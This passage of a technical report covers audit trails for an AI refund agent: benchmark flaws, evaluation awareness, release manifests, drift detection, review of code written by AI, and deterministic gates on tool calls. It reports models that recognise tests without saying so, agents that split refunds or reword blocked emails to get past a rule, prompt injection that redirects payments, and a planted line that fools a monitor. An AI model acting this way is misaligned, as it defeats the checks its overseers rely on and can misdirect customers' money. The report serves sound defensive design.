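A complete record is of little use if the test cases are wrong, and even well-known benchmarks have turned out to contain many bad ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which hidden tests check the model's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that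 did not appear in the task, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers complained most often that the tests covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. In a separate collection of programming tasks, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) judged 26.1% of the passing solutions to be wrong. False passes harm an audit trail more than false failures do, because they count as evidence that an unmet requirement was met.

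The shop can check each expected answer in T2 against the refund policy and keep the cases private. It also needs some cases that nobody uses while improving the prompt, because otherwise the prompt may be fitted to the test.

Correct test cases can still be too easy to reveal failures. In Huyut's first pilot, customers stated how many days had passed since they signed a contract, and every harness scored at least 97.3%. The main experiment used calendar dates, a longer manual and customers who argued back, and the average scores fell to between 87.3% and 92.1%. The agents often got the dates wrong. More runs of the pilot would have made its scores more precise but would not have revealed this problem.

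Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, reports UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percentage point in how often they complied, and another in which openly stated awareness had little effect. A refund conversation probably gives a model less reason to change its behaviour than a test of dangerous behaviour does. But a gap of one percentage point is as large as the upper limit on the failure rate that 300 clean runs establish, so the shop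 can't ignore it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Sampling live conversations

Real conversations avoid much of this problem because there is no artificial set-up for the model to recognise. If an employee reads one reply from each of 300 randomly chosen conversations every week and finds no bad promise, the 3/n bound applies to that week's traffic. The employee's error rate still matters. The sample also has to be random, since complaints alone would leave out customers who were happy with a promise the shop never meant to make.

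The drawback is that customers have already received the replies. A staged release limits the number of customers affected. The shop could send a random 1% of conversations, about 100 a day, to the new version and have employees read all of them for three days. If the new version breaks R2 in 1% of conversations, about three customers will receive a bad promise during the trial, compared with 100 a day after a full release. If none of the 300 conversations breaks R2, the shop can move to 10%. Three days at that level bring 3,000 conversations and, if none breaks R2, an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate. That is too many conversations for people to read, so a model has to do most of the grading, and its errors again affect the result. Three days without violations in July are also weak evidence of how the new version will handle returns after Christmas.

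When a reader finds a bad promise, the shop can add the conversation to T2 as a new case, linked to R2 and to the release that produced it. It should keep these cases separate from the random sample, because known failures can't show how often the agent fails.

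## Change records for models, prompts and code

A test result applies only to the release that was tested, so an investigator has to find out which release produced the disputed reply. This is usually easy with an ordinary program, because developers save each change to the source code as a commit, with an identifier that depends on its contents. If the shop's records show that commit 4e1b was running on 3 October, anyone with access to the code can read the version that handled the refund.

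The refund agent's commit covers the harness and the gate, but the agent's behaviour also depends on parts that can change without a new commit. The model runs on the provider's computers. An employee may edit the prompt in a web console, and the owner of an outside tool can reword the description that the model reads. A search index supplies passages from the refund policy, and the shop may rebuild it every night. The agent's memory grows with each conversation.

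Even the harness may belong to another company. OpenAI runs one for customers of its Agents API. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, this harness began running compaction in the background by default on 30 October 2026. Compaction replaces older parts of an agent's history with a shorter summary. Customers can switch background compaction off, but the harness changed slightly that day for those who had never touched the setting.

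### The release manifest

The release manifest in the test record has to cover all of these parts as well as the code. The shop keeps its prompts and settings separate from its code. Here are two manifests for the refund agent, from before and after a model change.

| Component | Release 41 | Release 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and gate code | Commit 4e1b | Commit 4e1b |
| Model and platform | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, Claude API | claude-sonnet-5-5, Claude API |
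| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2 | None |
| System prompt | Version 17 | Version 18 |
| Tool descriptions | Version 6 | Version 6 |
| Gate rules | G1, version 3 | G1, version 3 |
| Refund policy and search index | Policy of 1 September, index build 212 | Policy of 1 September, index build 212 |
| Memory rules | Notes per customer, kept for 90 days | Notes per customer, kept for 90 days |
| Compaction | After 40 messages, summary prompt version 2 | After 40 messages, summary prompt version 2 |

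The commit is the same in both columns, although the two releases may well treat a customer differently.

When the harness starts, it writes the manifest in a fixed format and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then copies the hash into every action record. The record of the 240-euro refund would contain the order number, the amount, the gate's decision and the manifest's hash, say 9c41. An investigator who looks up 9c41 finds version 17 of the prompt. The shop also has to keep the prompt, because nobody can recover a text from its hash. The test results stay outside the manifest because each test report has to include the manifest's hash.

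A list of release dates would be simpler, but it fails during a staged release, when two versions answer customers at the same time.

The hash is useful only if the manifest behind it is accurate. The harness should build the manifest from the files it has loaded, because a list typed by hand may be out of date. The harness can record only a name for the model, so it should also log the model name returned with each response. Memory changes too fast to list in a manifest, so the manifest can record the rules for memory, but the action record has to identify the notes that the model read. The same applies to an index that the shop rebuilds every night.

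### Replacing a retired model

The two releases differ because of a real model retirement. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Requests to a retired model fail, so if a shop had ignored the notice, its refund agent would have stopped working.

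On 2 October, an employee opens a change record with the reason, the deadline and every line of the manifest that has to change. These include the model's name and the shop's setting for temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Recent Claude models return an error when a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. A first trial also suggests that the new model needs a firmer wording of P2, the instruction about promises.

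The traceability table shows that T1's results for R1 still hold, but every T2 result for R2 is out of date. The shop reruns T1's 15 cases anyway, which takes seconds, and adds some refunds proposed by the new model, in case the model writes amounts in a form that the gate misreads.

The shop then runs T2 on both releases and checks the grader on fresh replies. It has until 30 November to do so, while the old model is still available.

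A named employee approves release 42. Her approval cites the manifest hash and the test report and states the scope of the release. If nobody has labelled the Dutch conversations, she can exclude Dutch customers or sign a waiver for the missing labels, with an expiry date. The release starts with 1% of conversations. Each increase gets its own entry with the time, the new share and the person who ordered it.

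Until 30 November, the shop can go back to release 41 by changing a setting. After that, it needs another fallback that it has already tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic says it will not retire before 17 February 2027. A rollback does not undo the promises release 42 made to customers or remove the notes it wrote to memory, which release 41 can still read. Each note should therefore carry the hash of the release that wrote it.

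### Snapshots, aliases and what providers promise

The manifest is reliable only if a model name always refers to the same model. A snapshot name always refers to one fixed version, but the provider can point an alias to a newer version. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025) states that aliases typically move within a week of a new release, and it advises using specific versions in production systems.

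A Claude model's name alone no longer shows whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6, in the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a snapshot's name will not change. The promise excludes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

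OpenAI regularly moves its chat-latest alias, most recently on 7 October 2026, and recommends other models for production. Its documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists only an undated name under snapshots. In September, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images but kept the models' names, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI announced this improvement, but a shop that let customers send photos of broken coffee machines would still have had outdated test results.

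Providers also differ in how much warning they give before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for the shorter period. Both companies now list undated aliases for retirement along with the dated versions, so using an alias does not avoid the problem.

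OpenAI let customers store prompts on its servers and call them by reference, but scheduled that feature to end on 30 November 2026. It told customers to move the prompt text into their own code. This should improve change records, because every edit there leaves a commit.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

An operator can't inspect a hosted model's weights, but it can send the same prompts again and compare the answers. Answers to the same prompt vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the comparison has to be statistical. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether replies from a trusted source and replies from the service under test could have come from the same distribution. The paper applied this test to commercial services, using reference models as the trusted source. The shop can use its own replies from October as the reference for November.

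The test needs a measure of how similar two replies are, such as the number of positions at which they contain the same word. The shop calculates the average similarity within October (A), within November (B) and between the months (C). If nothing has changed, replies from different months are about as alike as replies from the same month, so A + B − 2C is close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the shop shuffles the month labels many times and recalculates the value each time. If the real value is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, a change is likely. A shop that ran this test every day would get three or four false alarms a year.

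*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using far fewer tokens. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score z, and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens tie for the top score and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds between them move from 1 to 1 to about 1.01 to 1, too small a change to notice. At 0.001, they become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to get two different answers now almost always gets the same one. If one token had already been well ahead, the same update would have had no visible effect.

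The method sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples these 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five of them three times each. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, but it will do so for all five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a host's public changelog, which showed that the host had redirected an old Mistral model to a different, larger one. The study left out expensive models, so the rate may not apply to the leading ones.

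Some of the same researchers had already tracked log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token is, at 189 endpoints for more than four months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two of the providers they asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

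The shop can't use either of the cheap methods on its new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, or on GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5.5 rejects a custom temperature, and GPT-6 Astra supports neither a custom temperature nor log probabilities. The shop therefore has to compare whole replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* puts the cost of that method at $146 a year, compared with $0.14 for log probabilities. The difference hardly matters for a shop with one endpoint, though it would for someone monitoring hundreds.

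An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but not why they changed or whether the agent now makes more promises. The shop should then rerun T2 and open a change record with the date the difference first appeared. Using T2 conversations as the test prompts makes the test more likely to detect the changes that matter for R2.

### A ledger for the life cycle

All these steps leave records, and the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would put them in one ledger. Existing software reports technical events automatically. People enter decisions as events of their own, with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. The shop's change of model would produce entries like these:

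| What happened | Event type |
|---|---|
| T2 finished on release 42 | Evaluation |
| An employee approved the release | Approval |
| She accepted the gap in the Dutch cases until a stated date | RiskWaiver |
| The shop raised the share of conversations from 1% to 10% | RolloutChanged |
| The prompt changed from version 17 to 18 | ServingConfigChanged |
| The comparison of replies raised an alarm | DriftDetected |
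| A reader found a bad promise | IncidentOpened |
| The agent paid out 240 euros | None |

A third kind of human entry, the attestation, records statements such as "the licence permits this use". Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the actor and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own rules, for example that no deployment may finish without an approval that covers it.

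Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library as a proof of concept. It hooks into a common training tool, registers datasets and gives managers a command-line form for approvals and waivers. It records everything in one text file, where each entry contains a hash of the previous one so that a checker can detect edits. They conclude that the approach is practical, but they don't measure how much it slows a system down, and they leave it to future research to study how auditors would use it.

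The last row of the table shows a gap in what the library records. For a running system, it logs the path and duration of each web request, along with hashes of the request and the response. An investigator could use these to confirm that a saved message is genuine, but not to see that the model proposed a refund, that G1 held it or who released the money. The shop can connect the ledger to its action records by using the manifest hash as the deployment identifier. A search for 9c41 would then return both the approval of the release and every refund paid under it.

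### Bills of materials, signatures and attestations

The manifest also relies on parts made by others. A software bill of materials lists a product's components, with their versions, suppliers and licences. The two common formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the OWASP Foundation, now have fields for models and datasets. A customer can use the list to check quickly whether a product contains a faulty library or a withdrawn dataset. However, the list contains only what its author declared, so it can be incomplete.

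To sign a model, the publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files are the ones the key's holder signed. A build attestation is a signed statement from the service that turned source code into a finished program. It identifies the source, the build steps and the result.

| Record | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
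|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | The supplier declared these components | Whether the list is complete and correct |
| Model signature | Nobody has altered the files since the key's holder signed them | How the model was trained and how it behaves |
| Build attestation | The build service states that this program came from this commit | Whether the build service is trustworthy and the code is right |

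For the refund agent, a build attestation can link the running harness and gate to commit 4e1b, which is useful evidence for R1. The shop can't use a model signature because it never receives the model's files. Its only evidence about the model is what the provider says, its own tests and the comparison of replies. The shop can sign its manifests, which would later show which employee's key signed each one.

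### Changes that agents write

An agent may also have written the gate's code. A commit has a field for its author, but the field usually contains the name of the person whose computer made the commit. Some coding agents add a line that names them as co-author, and a developer can delete it. The shop could require more, in lines at the end of the commit message:

```
Hold refunds if the approver has left the company

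Requirement: R1
Change-Record: C-118
Written-By: coding agent, claude-opus-5-5
Prompted-By: J. Peeters
Session: s-7f20, transcript hash 5be1
Reviewed-By: M. Okafor
```

The session contains the prompt, the agent's steps and the output of any tests the agent ran. It can be long and may contain passwords, so the shop stores it elsewhere and puts only its identifier and hash in the commit. A later reader can look up the session to see what Peeters asked for, which may differ from what the code does.

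Public projects seldom keep records this complete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (code changes proposed for review) by the end of the study. The true share is higher because the method misses AI use that left no trace.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. These findings are compatible because only changes that somebody reviews can have rounds. Duma and colleagues also report that the people involved were often steering the agent, which is a poor substitute for an independent check.

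In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of them, and these got less scrutiny than changes from core members. When people worked without AI, non-owners' changes got more scrutiny than core members' changes. However, AI may not be the whole cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI pull requests, but the gap vanished when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain much of it.

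The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a single software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

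The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

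He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss outages and code that has become hard to maintain. Developers may also have given the AI safer tasks. The company had paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other firms may see different results.

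For an audit trail, the change in what an approval means matters more than the speed. An "approved" entry from 2024 probably meant that a colleague had looked at the code, while one from 2026 may come from a bot or from someone with twice the workload. About 38% of the review entries at this company came from automated accounts. He and colleagues had to identify these from account names, behaviour and templated text, and they checked doubtful cases by hand. The shop can save an investigator that work by recording whether each reviewer was a person or a program. For any change to G1, it can also require a written review from an employee who did not prompt the agent.

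## Deterministic gates on the agent's actions

A change to G1 needs this much care because G1 is between the model's output and the payment system. The model can propose any refund, but no money moves unless the gate allows the call.

Security engineers have long used the same design, which they call a reference monitor. When a program tries to open a file, part of the operating system checks the request against a policy, and the program has no other way to reach the file. The monitor has to check every request, resist tampering and be small enough to test thoroughly. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents and argues that a fixed policy suits a program whose purpose the developers know in advance, but not a general assistant. Sending money is right if the user asked the assistant to refund someone, but theft if she only asked for a summary of her inbox.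 The refund agent has a single purpose, so the shop can write its rules in advance.

Control engineers call a similar design runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify may steer an aircraft while a simple monitor watches its speed and altitude. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches to a simple, well-tested backup controller. The refund agent needs no backup because doing nothing is usually safe. The shop can still pay tomorrow. Refusing a payment can still cause harm if the shop owes the customer her money within 14 days, because a gate can't make the agent complete a required payment.

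### How a gate handles one call

Most of the steps below follow ScopeGate, a gate described in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026). ScopeGate can only allow or refuse a call. The option to hold a call for a person to review comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026).

1. The harness parses the model's output into a tool name and arguments. If no rule covers the tool, the gate refuses the call.
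2. The gate validates the arguments. The order number must have the right form, and the amount must be a finite number above zero.
3. The gate fetches the facts it needs from the shop's own databases, such as the price paid, earlier refunds and any approval.
4. The gate evaluates the rules. Refusal is the default, so a missing fact or a crash in the code also leads to a refusal.
5. The gate allows, refuses or holds the call. After a refusal, the model receives the reason. During a hold, the agent waits, and the gate evaluates the rules again once a person has decided.
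6. The harness executes an allowed call with exactly the arguments that the gate checked.
7. The harness records the call, the facts, the decision and the result.

In Mellafe Zuvic's own tests, an early version of ScopeGate accepted NaN as an amount. NaN is a value that computers use for an undefined number. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that blocks amounts above 200 euros does not block it. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the limit. The shop should therefore add malformed amounts to T1.

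The facts a gate checks have to come from a source the model can't write to. If a refund tool had an "approved" argument, the model could fill in "yes", and a customer's message might lead it to do so. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets it to misuse the authority it has. Mellafe Zuvic applies the same principle to the gate's rules. The operator has to write the limits and the lists of permitted accounts, and they must not change during a conversation.

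ScopeGate also requires each payment request to include an idempotency key, which is a unique label for one intended payment. If the connection fails and the harness sends the request again with the same key, the payment system recognises the duplicate and doesn't pay twice. The key has to come from the harness, because if the model wrote a new key for each attempt, the payment system would treat a retry as a new payment.

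### R1 as a rule

Version 3 of G1 looks at each refund on its own. Here is a version 4 that looks at the order, where the first line that matches decides:

```
G1, version 4: issue_refund(order, amount)

total = refunds already paid or reserved on this order + amount

1. refuse  if total is more than the price paid
2. allow   if total is at most 200.00
3. allow   if a valid approval covers this order and this total
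4. hold    if no employee has decided yet
5. refuse  in every other case
```

The difference shows up when the agent splits a refund:

| Proposed refund | G1, version 3 | G1, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 euros for a kettle | Allow | Allow |
| 240 euros for a coffee machine, no approval | Hold | Hold |
| 300 euros for a coffee grinder, as two payments of 150 | Allow both | Allow the first, hold the second |

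The two 150-euro calls are identical, so a rule that checks only the call can't treat them differently. Version 4 can tell them apart because it also uses the total the shop has already paid. ScopeGate's published algorithm compares each amount with a ceiling and keeps no running total, so it would allow both payments.

The agent could split a refund without bad intent. If it receives the message "refunds above 200 euros need approval", issuing two smaller refunds is an obvious way to complete the task.

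Only the owner of R1 can decide whether version 4 handles two cases correctly. If a customer returns two items from one order, a week apart, for 150 euros each, the second refund now has to wait for an employee. If a customer spreads her purchases over several orders, version 4 doesn't add up the refunds across them. R1 also needs a new version, because it mentions a refund and not the total refunded for an order. Otherwise, a reviewer who traces G1 back to R1 will find that the code enforces a limit that R1 doesn't contain.

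The running total also has to be correct when two calls arrive at once. If the gate reads a total of zero for both calls before either payment goes through, it allows both. The gate therefore has to reserve the first call's 150 euros in the database before it checks the second call.

### Rules about arguments, sources and history

*Progent* (2025) is a rule language for tool calls. Each rule in a policy allows or forbids one tool if the call's arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify what happens after a block. Such rules can enforce the 200-euro limit in version 3, but not the approval requirement, because the approval is not one of the call's arguments. AgentSpec is another language for rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. Its rules also mostly concern the current call, although Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using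 LLM Agents* that some take history into account.

A company can also use a general policy language it already uses for other software. Cedar, which Amazon developed, has permit and forbid rules about who may do what to which resource. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching forbid rule overrides any permit rule. Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, works on any structured data, but the policy author has to set refusal as the default. Neither language stores earlier requests, so the harness would have to look up the total and the approval and pass them in. Either language could then express version 4.

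Some rules depend on where a value came from. Suppose a customer's message asks the shop to send the money to a new bank account. The order and the amount may be correct, but the account number comes from text that anyone could have written. Attackers use such text to get a model to make calls that its operator never wanted. This is called prompt injection. FIDES, as Shah and Kathrotia describe it, labels each piece of data for trust and sensitivity and carries the labels through messages, tool results and arguments. A rule can then require that the account number has a trusted label. FIDES can also replace a sensitive tool result with a variable, so the model can refer to the result without reading it.

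Labels become less useful when the harness mixes trusted and untrusted data. If a summary of ten trusted messages and one untrusted message takes the lowest label among them, the gate will treat the whole summary as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately. For refunds, the shop can more simply leave the account out of the tool's arguments and always refund the card used for the order.

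Rules about history need a way to refer to earlier events. Temporal logic, a form of logic with symbols for time, provides one. Kekatos and colleagues use a version in which R1 would look like this:

□ ∀p. (large_refund(p) → ⧫ approved(p))

The box means "at every moment", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier moment". So whenever the agent pays a large refund p, somebody must already have approved p. The diamond can also have a time limit. In one of their examples, an agent may export data only if the user consented less than 24 hours ago. A monitor accepts an export made 12 hours after the consent but reports a violation if the same export is made 48 hours after it.

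Tiffany and colleagues describe permitted sequences of calls instead. If a user wants to refund whoever sent her money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. The agent can then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in an amount that appears there.

### What frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three libraries for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent can use, and they check some aspects of a call's form, such as whether an amount is a number. None checks by default whether the values are authorised, so a refund of 24,000 euros passes the same checks as one of 24 euros. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the types of action and the scope of the access key, but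 within those limits it passes on the amount and the customer as the model wrote them.

In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's income to a stranger's account, while ScopeGate refused the same call. In a related sandbox benchmark, text in the agent's task presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the work. Cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the leading models.

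The audit covers only the default behaviour of these frameworks. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe may have further controls on its servers that the public code doesn't show. The evidence for ScopeGate comes from its author. ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test set and all 29 that an attacking model tried after reading the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten harmless calls, but by the formula for clean runs, that result is compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusals of up to 26%.

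Several products let developers insert a gate. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks for this in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, and describes all of them as blocking, meaning that the tool waits for the decision. Mellafe Zuvic disagrees about LangChain and says its callbacks are for observing calls and can't reliably block them. The shop can test the version it uses by having the hook refuse a refund and checking whether the payment system still receives the request.

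### Speed and false alarms

AEGIS is a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. It extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies the operator's rules. Yuan and colleagues sent 1,000 calls through a local installation, and AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds. A model call often takes between one and 30 seconds, so customers would not notice the delay.

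Simple rules can be faster still. The rule-based layers of *Governed MCP* (2026) took about 11 microseconds in total, while its only model-based layer took 358 milliseconds. *AgentWall* (2026) averaged 0.2 milliseconds in a small self-test. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AEGIS figure, which includes a round trip to a separate server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) predicts tens to hundreds of milliseconds for rules that have to work out where each argument came from or whether a whole chain of calls is valid. It warns that attackers can exploit obvious shortcuts, such as skipping the check for minor calls. G1 needs only a few database queries, so the time it adds isn't a reason to leave it out.

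False alarms are a bigger problem. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its own test set, but it also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. These errors add up when an agent makes many calls. If errors were independent, the gate would interrupt about 21% of tasks with 20 harmless calls (1 − 0.988^20).

All six errors came from database queries that contained the word OR, which resembled a known attack pattern, so the errors were not independent. An agent that never writes such queries might trigger no false alarms, while one that writes them for every report could trigger one in nearly every task. The shop therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own calls. G1 doesn't scan for suspicious text, so it can't make this kind of error. Each hold takes some of an employee's time, but R1 requires it.

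Nian and colleagues cite the AEGIS results as evidence that auditable control of agents is practical. Yuan and Zhao, two of the three people behind AEGIS, also co-wrote that paper. The speed result is easy to believe, since comparing a few values takes a computer very little time. The perfect score on 48 chosen attacks is weaker evidence of how AEGIS would handle new ones, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their rules may miss unseen variants.

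### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about what must happen before an agent acts, using runs that other researchers had recorded. Their main source was AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether injected text can divert an agent from office, banking and travel tasks. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out. They applied the rules to 6,680 GPT-4o runs with attacks and 123 without.

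The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs (95% interval 22.0 to 37.8%). In about half of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 18% only at that call. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help choose runs for a person to review but could not serve as a gate.

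Much of this poor result comes from what the recordings lack. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true and each rule flagged every action of its type. The runs also have no timestamps, so no rule could use a time limit. A better log format would not have supplied the missing approvals, because each AgentDojo run has a single user message at the start and the user never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before it changes a booking or an order, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an explicit permission before the change.

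A more specific rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. This cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o, but Kekatos and colleagues also found a reduction when they combined 700 such runs from many models.

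This rule was also weak, because it accepted text that merely looked like an account record. One planted line turned off the alarm in 94% of the flagged banking runs. When the rule counted only recipients returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the planted line no longer worked, and the other results stayed the same. Without an attacker, the two versions gave identical results, so ordinary tests would not have shown which one the shop had.

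The study measured whether a rule would have fired on a recording. A live agent might react to a refusal by trying something else, which the study did not test.

From the gaps they found, Kekatos and colleagues derived twelve fields that each event needs before a monitor can check such rules. For the second 150-euro refund, a record could look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 16 November 2026, 14:02:11 |
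| actor | Refund agent |
| tool | issue_refund |
| action | Payment |
| object | Order 8841 |
| recipient | The card that paid for the order |
| source | Result of the agent's order lookup |
| approval_id | Empty |
| session_id | Conversation c-3107 |
| state_before | 150 euros refunded |
| state_after | 150 euros refunded, 150 on hold |
| trust_domain | The shop's own database |

The benchmarks record the tool and the action, and some runs also identify the object or recipient. A harness has access to all twelve when it makes the call, so recording them takes little extra work.

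### Requirement, rule and decision in one record

The twelve fields describe the event but not the gate's decision. The shop can add that in five lines:

```
Requirement: R1, version 2
Rule: G1, version 4
Facts read: 150.00 already refunded on order 8841; no approval found
Decision: hold
Manifest: d20e
```

These lines connect the requirement to a single payment, so an investigator can also start from R1 and list every refund that the rule allowed, refused or held. The shop has no comparable list for R2.

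The gate has to store the facts it read because the databases keep changing. By next year, the shop may have refunded more on order 8841, and the approver may have left. With the stored facts, anyone can rerun version 4 and get the same decision, which isn't possible with the model's part of the run. The shop can also test a new rule on old records. If somebody suggests lowering the limit to 150 euros, last month's facts will show how many more refunds employees would have had to approve.

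The log should also include refused calls. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the text of an email and tries again after a policy check blocks it. If the log contains only the email that was sent, a reader can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the rule. Similarly, two refunds of 120 euros look harmless unless the log also shows that the gate held a 240-euro refund a minute earlier.

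### What a gate cannot decide

Fixed rules still cannot handle R2. Kekatos and colleagues tested their five general rules on problems of meaning using R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve problems such as bad advice or leaked private details. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so a flag was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe.

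A gate also can't check for effects its authors didn't know about. The refund tool might send the customer a voucher or cancel her warranty whenever it pays out, but G1 would receive only an order number and an amount. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a tool's description may omit such side effects, so it also examines the tool's source code and its behaviour in trial runs. A gate can't check calls that bypass it either. AEGIS, for instance, doesn't cover calls that a program makes outside the AEGIS software kit.

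Finally, a permitted action can still be wrong. Suppose a customer returns an 80-euro kettle, and the agent refunds the 80-euro toaster from her other order. G1 allows the payment because the order exists, the price matches and no approval is necessary. Comparing the call with past behaviour wouldn't catch the mistake either, because an 80-euro refund for a toaster is a usual action. Agent-Sentry makes this kind of comparison. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it learns the usual patterns of an agent's actions and flags deviations, and it reportedly stops 94.3% of successful injections and lets 95.1% of harmless runs through. For the toaster refund, the gate's record can show that the payment complied with R1, but someone still has to read the conversation to find the mistake.

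### Where a model can help the gate

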